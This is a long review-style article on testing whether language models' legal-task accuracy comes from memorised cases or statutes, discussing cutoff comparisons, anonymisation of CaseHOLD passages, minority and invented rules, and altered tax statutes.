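A model might also pick the original because it reads more naturally than the paraphrases. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to avoid words that would look out of place in American tax law, but it may not always have succeeded. Researchers could check this by running the quiz on newly written problems, much as Cooper and colleagues tried their extraction method on books published after the models' training.

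A model that recognises the wording may not have memorised the answer. Every option in the quiz includes the same answer, so the quiz can't test whether the model has memorised it. GPT-4o had a κ of at least 24.5% but calculated only 10.4% of the tax amounts correctly.

### Decisions from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorised a decision issued after its training ended. If having test cases in the training data inflates a model's score, its accuracy should fall on later cases. A fall alone is weak evidence, because the later cases may be harder. Comparing models with different training cutoffs on the same cases helps separate the two explanations. Harder cases should lower every model's accuracy, while memorisation should produce a larger fall in models whose training ended before the decisions than in models that could have seen them.

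In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) made this comparison with court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. He tested nine models on 4,908 decisions dated up to 2023 and 1,099 from 2025 onwards. He compared earlier and later decisions only when they came from the same task and had the same correct answer, so that a change in the mix of cases would not affect the result.

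All nine models did worse on the recent decisions, by between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points. Two of them had published cutoffs before 2025, so their training data could not have included any decisions from that year. Llama 3.3 70B, with a cutoff of December 2023, lost 2.4 points, and Llama 4 Maverick, with a cutoff of August 2024, lost 2.1. The average loss was 2.25 points for these two and 1.87 for the other seven. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models, had the largest loss, at 3.0 points. Ovcharov sees no sign of memorisation in this pattern and thinks a change in the decisions themselves more plausibly explains the small overall decline.

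This is reasonable evidence about the tasks he used, but those tasks have little to do with deciding cases. In most of them, the model classifies a document, for example by the type of court that issued it. Only the French part includes a task on outcomes, in which the model predicts the result from the facts section without the ruling. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on that task, with 44.2%. Always giving the most common outcome would have scored 32%. The comparison by date pools all the tasks, so it can't show whether the models remembered outcomes. Some of the other seven models may also have been trained on few decisions from 2025, which would make the two groups more alike.

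How researchers write the questions can also make a drop appear or disappear. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compared fill-in-the-blank questions with questions that a language model wrote from the same documents, and the two sets produced very different patterns over time. The study also rewrote the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Earlier work had found a clear decline after the cutoff on the original problems, but the decline largely vanished on the rewritten ones. One possible reason is that a model's memory is tied to the original wording, so rewriting an old problem removes the advantage of having seen it. If so, a study that summarises old judgments in new words could find no drop even though the model has memorised them.

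### GPT-5.4 on human rights cases

The 30 human rights cases in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* are closer to judicial work. All concern freedom of expression, and GPT-5.4 had to decide whether the state had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers chose recent cases because they had found in early experiments that models memorised cases, especially famous ones.

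But the cases aren't recent enough to rule out memorisation. The court published them from April 2025 onwards, and GPT-5.4's training cutoff is August 31, 2025. The researchers estimate that about half could fall within the training period. They still expect little memorisation, because these judgments attracted less discussion than the older, famous ones.

They report results for 22 of the cases. GPT-5.4 agreed with the court in 82% of them with a basic prompt, and in 77% when the prompt also contained either an expert's description of the legal test or a test that the model had derived from the court's official guide. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%. With the basic prompt, the model matched the court in only one more case than this rule would have. Splitting the 22 cases at the cutoff would leave about 11 on each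 side, so each case would change the accuracy on its side by about nine points.

The study therefore can't show whether GPT-5.4 remembered any of the outcomes, but it tests whether correct predictions come with good reasoning. Three senior law students rated how completely the model covered each step of the legal analysis compared with the court. The average rating was 4.27 out of 5 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong. The correlation between the rating and a correct prediction was 0.08, practically zero.

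In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner, the students marked GPT-5.4 down for its analysis of whether the restriction had a basis in law. One of the model's answers relied heavily on a Turkish court's ruling that the restriction was unlawful, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that ruling. The answer said the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness but never reached a firm conclusion. The parties didn't dispute that the restriction was lawful, so the European court accepted that it was. GPT-5.4 could not have taken this into account, because the researchers had not given it the parties' submissions.

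The materials may also have made the task easier in one respect. GPT-5.4 received an average of about 5,000 words of facts and national law, taken from the judgment itself, along with a list of the precedents the court cited in its reasoning, which a judge wouldn't have at the start of a case.

### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court suits tests on later cases because its briefs are public and it decides most of its argued cases in terms that run from October to early the following summer. In an early test in June 2024, Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the court, gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the briefs in the cases that the court had decided so far that term and asked it to decide them. He reported in his newsletter that it reached the same result as the court in 27 of 37 cases.

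Claude 3 Opus's training data ended in August 2023, before the term began, so it should not have contained the decisions. Claude got 27 of the 37 cases right, but someone who always guessed "reversed" would also have been right in most cases, because the court reverses lower courts more often than it upholds them. When Claude and the court disagreed, Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive, but that was the opinion of one reader who knew which analysis was Claude's.

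Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model to forecast the justices' votes. He used about a thousand decisions since 2010, along with lower-court rulings, briefs and transcripts of oral argument. He tested the model on the term that began in October 2024, which he had left out of the training data. It correctly predicted 82% of the case outcomes and 74% of the individual votes. Human predictions collected on a website were correct for 76% of the outcomes and 80% of the votes. A recent term has only 50 to 60 full cases, so the six-point difference in outcomes is three or four cases.

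Stiglitz also cites a study by Haim and colleagues, in which general-purpose models without special training correctly predicted 76% to 82% of the outcomes in the court's previous term, which ended in July 2024. Those figures are forecasts only if the models' training ended before the decisions came out, because a model with a later cutoff could have read the results.

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, ran a cleaner test by asking GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every argued case in the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term opened, so their original training data could not have included the decisions. They found that the usual measures of accuracy overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the court's ordinary ideological divisions. The models also predicted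 such divisions too often, especially in politically charged cases that the court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

These errors suggest that the models relied on something they had learned about the justices, even though they could not have memorised the outcomes. Testing a model on later cases therefore rules out only one of the four kinds of memory, memory of a case's outcome. The model can still use what it learned about how similar cases usually end and how each justice usually votes.

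Stiglitz's model learned some of these patterns too. For example, it learned that Justice Clarence Thomas tends to vote for reversal when Justice Sonia Sotomayor criticises the respondent, the party defending the lower court's ruling, during oral argument. This helps predict his vote, but it isn't a legal reason to reverse. The model was most accurate on cases decided in June, which often include the most controversial ones, and got 90% right. Stiglitz thinks these cases tend to divide the court along predictable lines, ideological and otherwise.

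He also trained a version of the model without the oral argument transcripts. Accuracy fell, by a lot for Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson and hardly at all for Thomas and Justices Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett. This suggests the forecasts depended partly on the case materials. But the transcripts contain both legal arguments and clues about how the justices are leaning, and the fall in accuracy doesn't show which the model used.

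### How the outcome can still reach the model

Much of a case is usually public before the final decision. By the time a case reaches the Supreme Court, at least one lower court has ruled on it, and lawyers and journalists may have written about it for years. If the Court upholds the lower court's ruling, a model that remembers that ruling can give the right answer without reading the briefs. Comparing the model's training cutoff with the date of the final decision won't detect this. A researcher can instead ask the model about cases without supplying any materials, and compare its accuracy when the Court upheld the ruling with its accuracy when the Court reversed it.

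The case materials can also give away the outcome. According to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which examines UK Employment Tribunal decisions, most research on predicting judgments uses text that courts published after deciding the case. Judges already know the result when they choose which facts to include and how to describe them. The paper cites earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which accuracy fell when researchers trained models on documents written before the judgment instead of summaries written after it. The facts that GPT-5.4 received also came from finished judgments, so choosing newer cases would not have solved this.

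Ovcharov found an extreme case in a Dutch task that involved telling court rulings from advisory opinions. A keyword search with no language model got 96% right, because the documents usually contain the name of their type. When he hid those names, the accuracy of Qwen3 32B, a model from Alibaba, fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model did depend on the materials it was given, but only on the words that named the document type.

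Some researchers test models on old cases by telling them to ignore everything after a certain date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) shows that later information can still leak into the predictions. In *Hargress v. SSA*, a 2018 appeal over Social Security benefits, two of the methods compared in the paper predicted the correct outcome with complete certainty. The leaked statements behind the prediction included the date of the appeals court's decision. A method that blocked later court records still rated the correct outcome more likely, but gave the other outcome a 15% chance. Legal questions produced less leakage on average than the other kinds of question in the study, because the models could usually answer them from older precedents and the earlier history of the case.

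A model can also get the later history wrong. In an example from *TEMPO* (2026), the model had to predict the result of another Social Security case, *Luther v. Berryhill*, using only information up to June 4, 2018. Three of the six pieces of evidence it produced came from after that date, including two rulings against Luther. But Luther won, so the model may have invented the rulings. Leaked information therefore doesn't always improve accuracy.

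Even a model whose training ended before the decision may find the judgment if it can search the web. Restricting the search to older pages does not fully solve this, because a page with an early date may have been updated later. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) uses a language model to check each passage for later information and score how much that information would help answer the question. For a test of legal decision-making, it is simpler to turn search off and supply a fixed set of documents.

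Cutoff dates are also inexact. A developer may give a single date for the main training data and then train the model further on newer text. Researchers can leave a gap of several months between the stated cutoff and the first test case, but then fewer cases remain. The newest models already have the fewest later cases, and each new version with a later cutoff makes part of the old test set unusable.

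Finally, the law and the mix of disputes change over time. In a study of Ukrainian court decisions, models trained on decisions from before the war with Russia did much worse on decisions made after the full-scale invasion of 2022, with scores averaged across categories falling by up to 27 percentage points. The war brought an unusually large change in Ukrainian law, but the result shows why a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff can't be attributed to memorisation without a comparison such as Ovcharov's.

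The surest way to keep the outcome out of a test is to record the model's answer before the court rules. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) did this on a small scale with *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police demands for phone location data. After the oral argument, it gave three commercial legal AI products the same case materials and asked each to simulate the court's decision. The results were published in June 2026, while the case was still pending. One case is almost no evidence of accuracy, but a researcher could do the same for a whole term. To learn whether the answers depend on the briefs, the researcher would also need to run each case with the briefs changed or removed.

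## Does the answer survive when case names and citations are replaced?

In an anonymisation test, researchers replace the names and citations in a case with invented ones, ask the model the same question again and compare the answers. If the model was relying on recognising the case by name, its accuracy should fall. Researchers can run this test on a case of any age, which helps because there are fewer cases from after the training cutoff of a newer model.

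The main legal results come from CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice dataset that Zheng, Guha and colleagues introduced in *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021).

### A missing holding and five candidates

American judges often cite a case and state its holding in parentheses after the citation. Zheng and colleagues used these notes from the Harvard case law collection to create about 53,000 questions, of which 5,314 form the test set. In each question, the model receives a passage with the holding replaced by a marker and picks the missing holding from five candidates. The passages average 136 words. One candidate is the holding the judge wrote, and a program chose the other four from other citations because their wording is similar to the correct one. A law student got 94% right on a pilot version.

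One question comes from a dispute over the restaurant name "Del Monico's". The court writes that the defendants' unauthorised use of the name was likely to confuse consumers. It then cites a 2011 decision by a federal trial court in New York, *CommScope, Inc. v. CommScope (U.S.A.)*, and the marker follows. The candidates, in short, are:

- The plaintiff had a valid claim under section 349, New York's law on deceptive business practices, because the defendant registered a company name confusingly similar to the plaintiff's CommScope trademark.
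- The plaintiff had a valid claim for breach of contract because the government failed to buy insurance as agreed.
- The plaintiff had a valid claim for tortious interference.
- The plaintiff had no valid claim for inducement to breach a contract.
- The plaintiff had a valid claim in his individual capacity.

The first candidate is correct, and a model can find it in several ways. It can match the subject, since only the first candidate is about confusing names, as the passage is. It can recall the CommScope decision. It can also match the word "CommScope" in the citation to the same word in the first candidate, which takes neither memory nor knowledge of law.

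Zheng and colleagues trained their own legal model on 90% of the decisions in the collection and built the questions from the other 10%. That kept the question passages out of the legal training data, but the model could still have learned a cited case's holding from the many other opinions that cite it. They warned that some of the model's advantage might come from key words such as case names, and suggested that later studies separate that part from the rest. They didn't regard such knowledge as cheating, since one stated goal of the task is to test whether a model understands "case names and their holdings".

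### Invented citations

Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, took up that suggestion. He instructed GPT-4o-mini to replace every case name in the passages with a plausible alternative, use the same replacement throughout, and change the numbers and the court in each citation. The legal reasoning, punctuation and sentence structure had to stay the same. In one passage, *In re Allstate* became *In re Nationwide*, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, became the Sixth. The median passage changed by 91 characters, or about 10% of its text, while the candidate holdings did not change.

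GPT-4o's macro F1 fell from 0.744 on the original passages to 0.728 on the rewritten ones, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

Macro F1 combines two measures for each answer letter. Precision is the share of the model's "A" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions with A as the correct answer on which the model chose A. Their combination is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

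Suppose A is the correct answer to 1,000 questions, and the model chooses A 1,100 times and is right 800 times. Its precision for A is 800/1,100, or 72.7%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 is 0.762. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the five letters' F1 scores. CaseHOLD lists the candidates in random order, so macro F1 is very close to accuracy. The fall of 0.016 is therefore about 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, or about 85 of the 5,314 questions.

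Arvin calls the result "not conclusive" but says it gives some confidence that GPT-4o's score does not come from memorised case law.

### The answers that changed

If 88% of the answers stayed the same, about 640 changed, far more than the net loss of 85 right answers. Very different mixes of changes could produce that loss. At one extreme, 85 right answers became wrong, no wrong answers became right, and about 550 moved between wrong candidates. At the other, about 360 right answers became wrong and about 275 wrong ones became right. If the names caused all of the changes, the share of questions that GPT-4o could answer only with the real names could be anywhere from under 2% to nearly 7%.

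Large changes in both directions are common in this dataset. Zheng and colleagues' legal model scored six points higher than a general one. The legal model alone was right on 13% of the questions and the general model alone on 7%, so exactly one model was right on a fifth of the test.

The names may not have caused the changes. Arvin cites earlier research in which even an extra space changed models' answers. He uses it to argue that his rewritten passages differ enough from the training text, but it also means that some answers would have changed after any rewriting. The study lacks a control for this, a third version of each passage that keeps the real names and citations but replaces about 10% of the other text with harmless synonyms. If 12% of the answers also changed in that version, the invented names would have had no visible effect of their own, but if only 3% changed, rewording alone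 would not explain most of the original 12%.

Memory would be one possible explanation, but the rewriting can also introduce problems. In Arvin's printed example, GPT-4o-mini followed an instruction to change the reporter and assigned a federal appeals decision to P.2d, a series that reports state court decisions. This might confuse a model that knows American citations. In the CommScope question, an invented name in the passage would no longer match the trademark in the correct candidate, so the model would lose a clue from the prompt rather than from memory.

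A model's score can also stay the same when the way it works changes. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) gave models research tasks about companies, with real or anonymised names. A DeepSeek model got 29 of 48 right in both versions, but it made an average of 22.6 tool calls with the real names and 28.9 without them.

### Four versions of each passage

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, repeated the anonymisation test on ten models, nine of them newer than any in Arvin's study, and added two conditions. Demir mainly studied what models do when the right holding is missing from the list, but in an appendix he tested whether their answers depend on recognising the cited case.

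He drew 500 test questions at random and had GPT-6 Luna rewrite the passages, then checked each one automatically. He discarded 76 because the rewriting had changed too much and 18 because the program could not locate the cited case's citation, which left 406. Each model answered these questions in four versions:

- the original passage
- the passage with invented case names and citations
- the passage with the cited case's citation removed and the rest intact
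- the citation of the cited case alone, with no passage

All four versions include the five candidates, so random guessing would score 20%. Jev, pplx-decider, d1-ultra and GPT-6 Luna Decisions are "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, starting with the model that did best from the citation alone.

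| Model | Citation only | Original | Citation removed | Names and citations replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.4 | 88.7 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 71.2 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 89.4 |
| d1-ultra | 63.1 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 53.0 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 46.6 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 72.7 |
| Jev 1.14 | 45.3 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
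| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 41.7 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 41.1 | 73.4 | 71.9 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.7 | 70.7 | 68.2 | 67.5 |

Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74.4% of the time. Some of those answers were lucky guesses. If it knew a share k of the holdings and guessed evenly among the five options on the rest, its score would be k + 0.2(1 − k), so k would be 68%. Even that probably overstates its memory, because a citation contains hints. A name like "United States v. Smith" suggests a criminal case, and a party's name, such as CommScope, can appear in the correct answer. Still, such a high score is hard to explain unless the model remembers a good deal of case law.

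Replacing every name and citation lowered the ten models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, and removing the cited case's citation lowered it by 0.5 to 5.2. Demir concludes that the models "know much of the case law", but that their answers don't depend on it. Gemini got 360 answers right with the citations and 339 without them. If it had found its answers by recognising the cited cases, removing the citations should have brought its score much closer to chance.

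The sample is small for differences of this size. Each question is worth a quarter of a percentage point, so Gemini's loss of 3.2 points under anonymisation is a net loss of 13 questions. If 13 answers changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If 31 changed from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. Demir does not report these counts, or confidence intervals for this table. All ten models lost accuracy in both conditions, which suggests that the small losses are real, but the models answered the same questions, so they are not ten independent tests.

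The 406 questions may also be slightly easier than the rest. All ten models scored 0.5 to 3.3 points higher on the original versions of these questions than on the full test. Passages full of case names need the most rewriting, so the automatic check may have removed some of the passages where names matter most.

The losses also don't match how many cases each model recognised. Mistral Small recognised relatively few cases from the citation, but it lost the most when the names changed, 5.7 points, and only 1.5 when the citation was removed. If it had been relying on its memory of the cited case, removing the citation should have hurt about as much as replacing it. Other case names in the passage may have helped it, since the removal left those in place. But it is at least as plausible that the model was sensitive to the rewriting itself, and Demir's design has no harmless rewording to test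 for that.

### Two routes to the same holding

Gemini got 302 of the 406 questions right from the citation alone and 339 right from the passage without the citation, so it must have got at least 235 right both ways (302 + 339 − 406). For those questions, the test cannot show whether Gemini used the citation or the passage when it had both. It may have recognised the case in the original version and worked from the passage only when the citation was removed.

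The same reasoning can be applied to the passage. Gemini lost 58 right answers without the whole passage, compared with 21 without the citation. It kept most of its accuracy without the passage, but that doesn't show that it ignores the passage. The evidence of reliance is much stronger for GPT-4o-mini. It lost 146 right answers without the passage and only 10 without the citation, so most of its score depended on what it read.

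The result therefore supports a narrower claim about the strongest models, that they rarely need to recognise the cited case to choose its holding. A researcher could test whether they use their memory of a case when they have it by making the passage and the citation point to different holdings. For example, the Del Monico's passage could cite a real decision about tortious interference instead of CommScope, and the candidates could include that decision's holding. A model working from the passage would still choose the trademark holding, while one working from memory of the citation would choose the tortious interference holding.

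### Recognising a case without its name

CaseHOLD passages come from published opinions, and anonymisation leaves about 90% of a passage unchanged. A model that has memorised the opinion might therefore still be able to predict the next words. In Arvin's example, *In re Allstate* becomes *In re Nationwide*, but a long quotation from the case and the section numbers of the statutes stay the same. Demir acknowledges that his checks cannot rule out that these passages were in the models' training data.

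Paraphrasing a case as well as replacing its names might not do much more to prevent recall. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) masked the subjects' names in Wikipedia biographies and asked models to identify them from either the original text or a full paraphrase. With the first 1,000 characters of each page, the better models got the name at least partly right 35% of the time from the original and 33% from the paraphrase. With eight sentences of each, the scores were 33% and 28%, though the paraphrased sentences were shorter and may have left out information. Recalling a name is a different task from recalling a holding, but the result suggests that models can retrieve what they know about a subject without seeing the wording they were trained on.

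Distinctive facts can identify a case even when its name is replaced. In one CaseHOLD passage, the court discusses a statute that lets officers board ships, Coast Guard inspections on the high seas, and more intrusive searches on reasonable suspicion. It then cites *United States v. Wright-Barker*. All eight models that Arvin tested on the original passage chose the right holding, that a reasonable-suspicion requirement for searches on the high seas satisfies the Fourth Amendment. A careful reader could work that out from the passage, but a model that knows the case could also recognise it under an invented name, because few American cases fit the description.

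Nyffenegger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether models could identify people in anonymised court decisions. They tested 7,673 rulings by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which checked the guesses because it alone knew the names. Two small models trained on legal text each identified one person across the whole set. GPT-4, which the researchers tried on 50 of the rulings, answered that the person was not in the text. For seven rulings, the researchers had worked out the person's identity themselves from newspaper reports. No model could name any of the seven people from memory, but GPT-4 named five when given relevant articles.

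They concluded that the risk was minimal for the time being, but the models they tested are now several generations old. GPT-4 could match a description to a name when the person was well known. It identified 71% of the people in the masked Wikipedia pages, counting partial names and allowing five guesses. Its failure on the rulings may reflect how obscure the litigants were, or OpenAI's efforts to stop it from naming private people.

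Newer models do better, at least on people with a public profile. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, removed the direct identifiers and asked models to name the speaker. Without web search, three open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 Flash from Demir's table, identified between 15% and 28% of the speakers. The interviews were not court documents, and Wen and Li explicitly asked the models to identify someone, which a legal question does not do. But the models could identify people from memory using details such as their careers.

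Removing names hides a case even less well when the model can search for the original judgment. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which human annotators had marked the identifying details for masking. They had a small model, Qwen3 4B, restore those details with the help of a document database. When the database held only general background, such as case summaries and legal reports, the model restored at most 15.3% of the details exactly. Adding the original judgments raised this to 57.2%, and to 81.5% for details that identify a person directly, such as names. The text left after masking was often enough to find the right passage in the original. A model that memorized a judgment in training might make the same match, although recall from memory is less reliable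 than a database.

### Choosing a holding and deciding a dispute

In a CaseHOLD passage, the judge has already stated the legal point and chosen a precedent to support it, so the model only has to find the candidate holding that fits. Several wrong candidates usually concern another area of law, as four of the five do in the CommScope question. By contrast, GPT-5.4 had to decide the human rights cases in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* and justify its decisions. The European court's assessments in those cases refer to an average of 25 facts and 10 to 15 precedents.

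The names also play a different role in CaseHOLD because they belong to precedents. A judge may recall precedents, so it would not be improper for a model to remember *Wright-Barker*. Neither Arvin nor Demir tested whether models remembered the outcome of the case being decided, since CaseHOLD has no questions about who won.

To test a model's decisions by anonymisation, researchers would take a complete case file, replace the names of the parties, witnesses, places and judges, and ask the model for the outcome. For comparison, they would also keep the real names and make only harmless changes to the wording. If the outcome changed more often when the names were replaced, that would be evidence that the model had been using them. If it did not, the model might still have recognised the case from its facts, which are harder to disguise than names because changing them can change the correct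 decision.

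## Does a model apply a rule that is rare, invented or altered?

Replacing the names in a case leaves the law unchanged, so a model that has memorised the usual rule can still answer correctly. To test whether a model applies the rule in the prompt, researchers give it a rule that few places follow, an invented rule, or a real statute with altered numbers, and check whether its answers change accordingly.

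If the prompt states the rule in full and the facts are simple, the model can apply the rule without remembering any law. Its accuracy should then be about the same for a rule that every state follows and a rule that nobody has ever followed. If accuracy depends on how common the rule is, something from training is probably affecting the answers. The hard part is keeping everything else equal, because a rare rule may also be longer or more difficult to apply.

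### Statutes made of nonsense words

An early version of this test used rules that no model could have seen. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) gave the most capable GPT-3 model of the time short statutes containing invented words. In one, section 1001(b) defines a "soultratessly" as any oxideney or chastiles, and section 1001(c) defines a "parkinse" as any portle or frestes. They told GPT-3 that Alexis is a portle and asked whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis. It doesn't, because portles come under (c). GPT-3 restated both definitions almost word for word and then concluded that (b) applied.

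GPT-3 failed to apply the statute in the prompt. It can't have confused the statute with a remembered rule about portles, because there isn't one. The researchers found that it regularly made such mistakes on statutes that people find easy. A wrong answer under an invented rule may therefore only mean that the model is bad at following rules.

The same researchers gave GPT-3 100 true-or-false questions about real tax law, with and without the statute. Its best score was 71, with the statute and no worked examples. Without the statute, the same prompt scored 38, which is worse than guessing. But when the prompt contained ten worked examples, GPT-3 scored 57 both with and without the statute.

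When the prompt left out the statute, GPT-3 sometimes recited it from memory incorrectly. It gave section 152(d)(2)(A) as a rule about brothers and sisters, but that subparagraph covers children and their descendants, and the next one covers brothers and sisters. It made a similar mistake when the prompt included the statute. It correctly worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother, but then applied the subparagraph on parents instead of the one on step-parents. A mix-up between neighbouring provisions is therefore not evidence that a model answered from memory.

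GPT-3 is long out of date, and a newer model may well solve the portle problem. But even with better models, nonsense statutes can't show whether memory of one rule interferes with applying another, because they don't contradict anything a model learned in training. Testing for interference requires a supplied rule that conflicts with a familiar one.

### Majority, minority and hypothetical rules

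American states follow different rules on many legal questions. Doyle and Tucker (2026) studied three areas of law in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. These were damages, hearsay (out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert) and noncompete agreements, in which workers promise not to join a competitor. In each area, the researchers compared a rule that most states follow (the majority rule), one that few follow (the minority rule) and one that no state follows (a hypothetical rule).

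They wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts for each area. The facts were simple enough that each rule led to a definite result, and changing the rule changed that result. Every prompt told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, then gave it one of the rules and a set of facts.

Suppose a driver suffers $100,000 in losses in a crash that was 30% her own fault. Most states would reduce her damages by her share of the fault and award $70,000. A few, including Virginia and Maryland, generally award nothing to someone who was even partly at fault. An invented rule might reduce damages by twice her share, leaving $40,000. A model that applies the rule in the prompt should give a different answer under each of these three rules, even though the facts are the same.

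Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical ones, though their abstract doesn't give the size of the gaps. They conclude that models' performance on legal tasks may depend on how similar the tasks are to the training data, and that common rules may interfere with uncommon rules that contradict them.

Models did better on hypothetical rules than on minority rules, so lack of familiarity can't fully explain the results. If models simply did worse on rules they had seen less often, they should have done worst on hypothetical rules, because no state's statutes or opinions contain them. Minority rules appear in the law of the states that follow them.

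Interference from the common rule could explain the low scores on minority rules, but this explanation needs a further assumption. In the crash example, the Virginia rule and the invented rule both contradict the common rule, so we might expect it to interfere with both equally. Minority rules may score lower than invented ones because textbooks and opinions often discuss a minority rule together with the majority rule, sometimes only to explain why most courts reject it. The wording of the minority rule could then make the majority rule's answer more likely, while a newly invented rule has no such association. The order of the results fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

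The minority rules may also have been harder to apply. Real rules develop exceptions over time, while a researcher who invents a rule for an experiment can keep it simple. Using the same facts with every rule does not control for how difficult each rule is to apply.

Another weakness is that the number of states that follow a rule is only a rough guide to how often the rule appears in training data. California is one of only a handful of states that void almost all noncompete agreements. But it is the most populous state, and its ban is so well known that it may appear in more training text than the rules of a dozen small states. If some of the minority rules were common in the training data, though, unfamiliarity would be even less likely to explain the low scores on them.

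The test is also small. With 10 sets of facts in an area, each set accounts for 10 percentage points of a model's accuracy in that area. Testing more models or repeating the questions doesn't solve this, because one unusually difficult set of facts could lower every model's score.

The wrong answers would be better evidence of interference than the overall accuracy. If the prompt gives the Virginia rule in the crash example, a model that awards $70,000 has probably applied the common rule, while one that awards $30,000 has made some other mistake, perhaps confusing the driver's share of the fault with the other driver's. If most of the wrong answers were $70,000, that would be strong evidence of interference. This method only works when there are several possible wrong answers. If the question is whether a statement is admissible, a model that applied the common rule and one that misread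 the facts may give the same wrong answer.

In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested a similar conflict between familiar and unfamiliar rules, using 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. From the same positions, the moves of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reduced their estimated chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rules as under the ordinary ones. Higher reasoning effort narrowed the gap. But the average loss doesn't show whether the models played the best move from ordinary chess or miscalculated under the atomic rules.

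### Tax law with different numbers

Tax calculations suit this kind of test because they have many possible wrong answers. SARA is the tax dataset whose original wording many models recognised in the contamination quiz. It is based on nine sections of the US federal tax code. Its creators edited these sections to remove ambiguity and make them self-contained. They also translated every statute and case by hand into Prolog, a programming language for stating facts and rules, so that a computer can work out the correct answer to every question.

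SARA is well known partly because OpenAI used it to demonstrate GPT-4's reasoning at the model's launch, as Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) note in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*. To get questions that models could not have memorised, Kordjamshidi and colleagues created a set of variants in 2026 called SARA+. They had GPT-5.2 make the changes and checked the new rules and some of the new cases by hand. The variants are:

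- a rule change, which alters numbers and dates in the statutes but leaves the cases as they were
- a case change, which alters the figures in the cases by up to 30% but keeps the original statutes
- both changes together
- a paraphrase of the questions that don't involve calculation, with the same facts and answers

The first three variants can distinguish between remembering a rule and remembering an answer. Suppose, in an invented example, that Alice earns $50,000. The original statute lets her deduct $6,000, and taxes the first $30,000 of what remains at 15% and the rest at 28%. Her taxable income is $44,000, so she owes

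0.15 × $30,000 + 0.28 × $14,000 = $8,420

The altered statute raises the deduction to $8,000 and the threshold for the higher rate to $34,000. Her taxable income is now $42,000, and she owes

0.15 × $34,000 + 0.28 × $8,000 = $7,340

The table adds a case change that raises her income by 10%, to $55,000.

| What the model does | Original | Rule changed | Income changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
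| Applies the supplied statute | $8,420 | $7,340 | $9,820 | $8,740 |
| Applies the remembered statute | $8,420 | $8,420 | $9,820 | $9,820 |
| Repeats the remembered answer | $8,420 | $8,420 | $8,420 | $8,420 |

If only her income changes, a model that remembers the original statute still gets the right answer, but one that remembers only the original answer gets it wrong. If the statute changes too, these two models and one that applies the altered statute give three different amounts. With the original income, a model that used the new deduction but the old threshold would answer $7,860, so that answer would suggest it partly remembered the original statute.

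### What changed when the numbers changed

Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested 12 models on these variants. They put the statutes in the prompt and told the models to treat the supplied law as controlling, "even if it differs from your own knowledge". This instruction is clearer than many users would give, so it should make the models more likely to apply the supplied law.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The true-or-false columns cover the 100 true-or-false questions that involve calculation. Tax amounts had to be correct to the dollar. "Rule", "Case" and "Both" indicate what changed. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the study's figures for each model.

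| Model | True/false: original | Rule | Case | Both | Tax amount: original | Rule | Case | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 76 | 74 |
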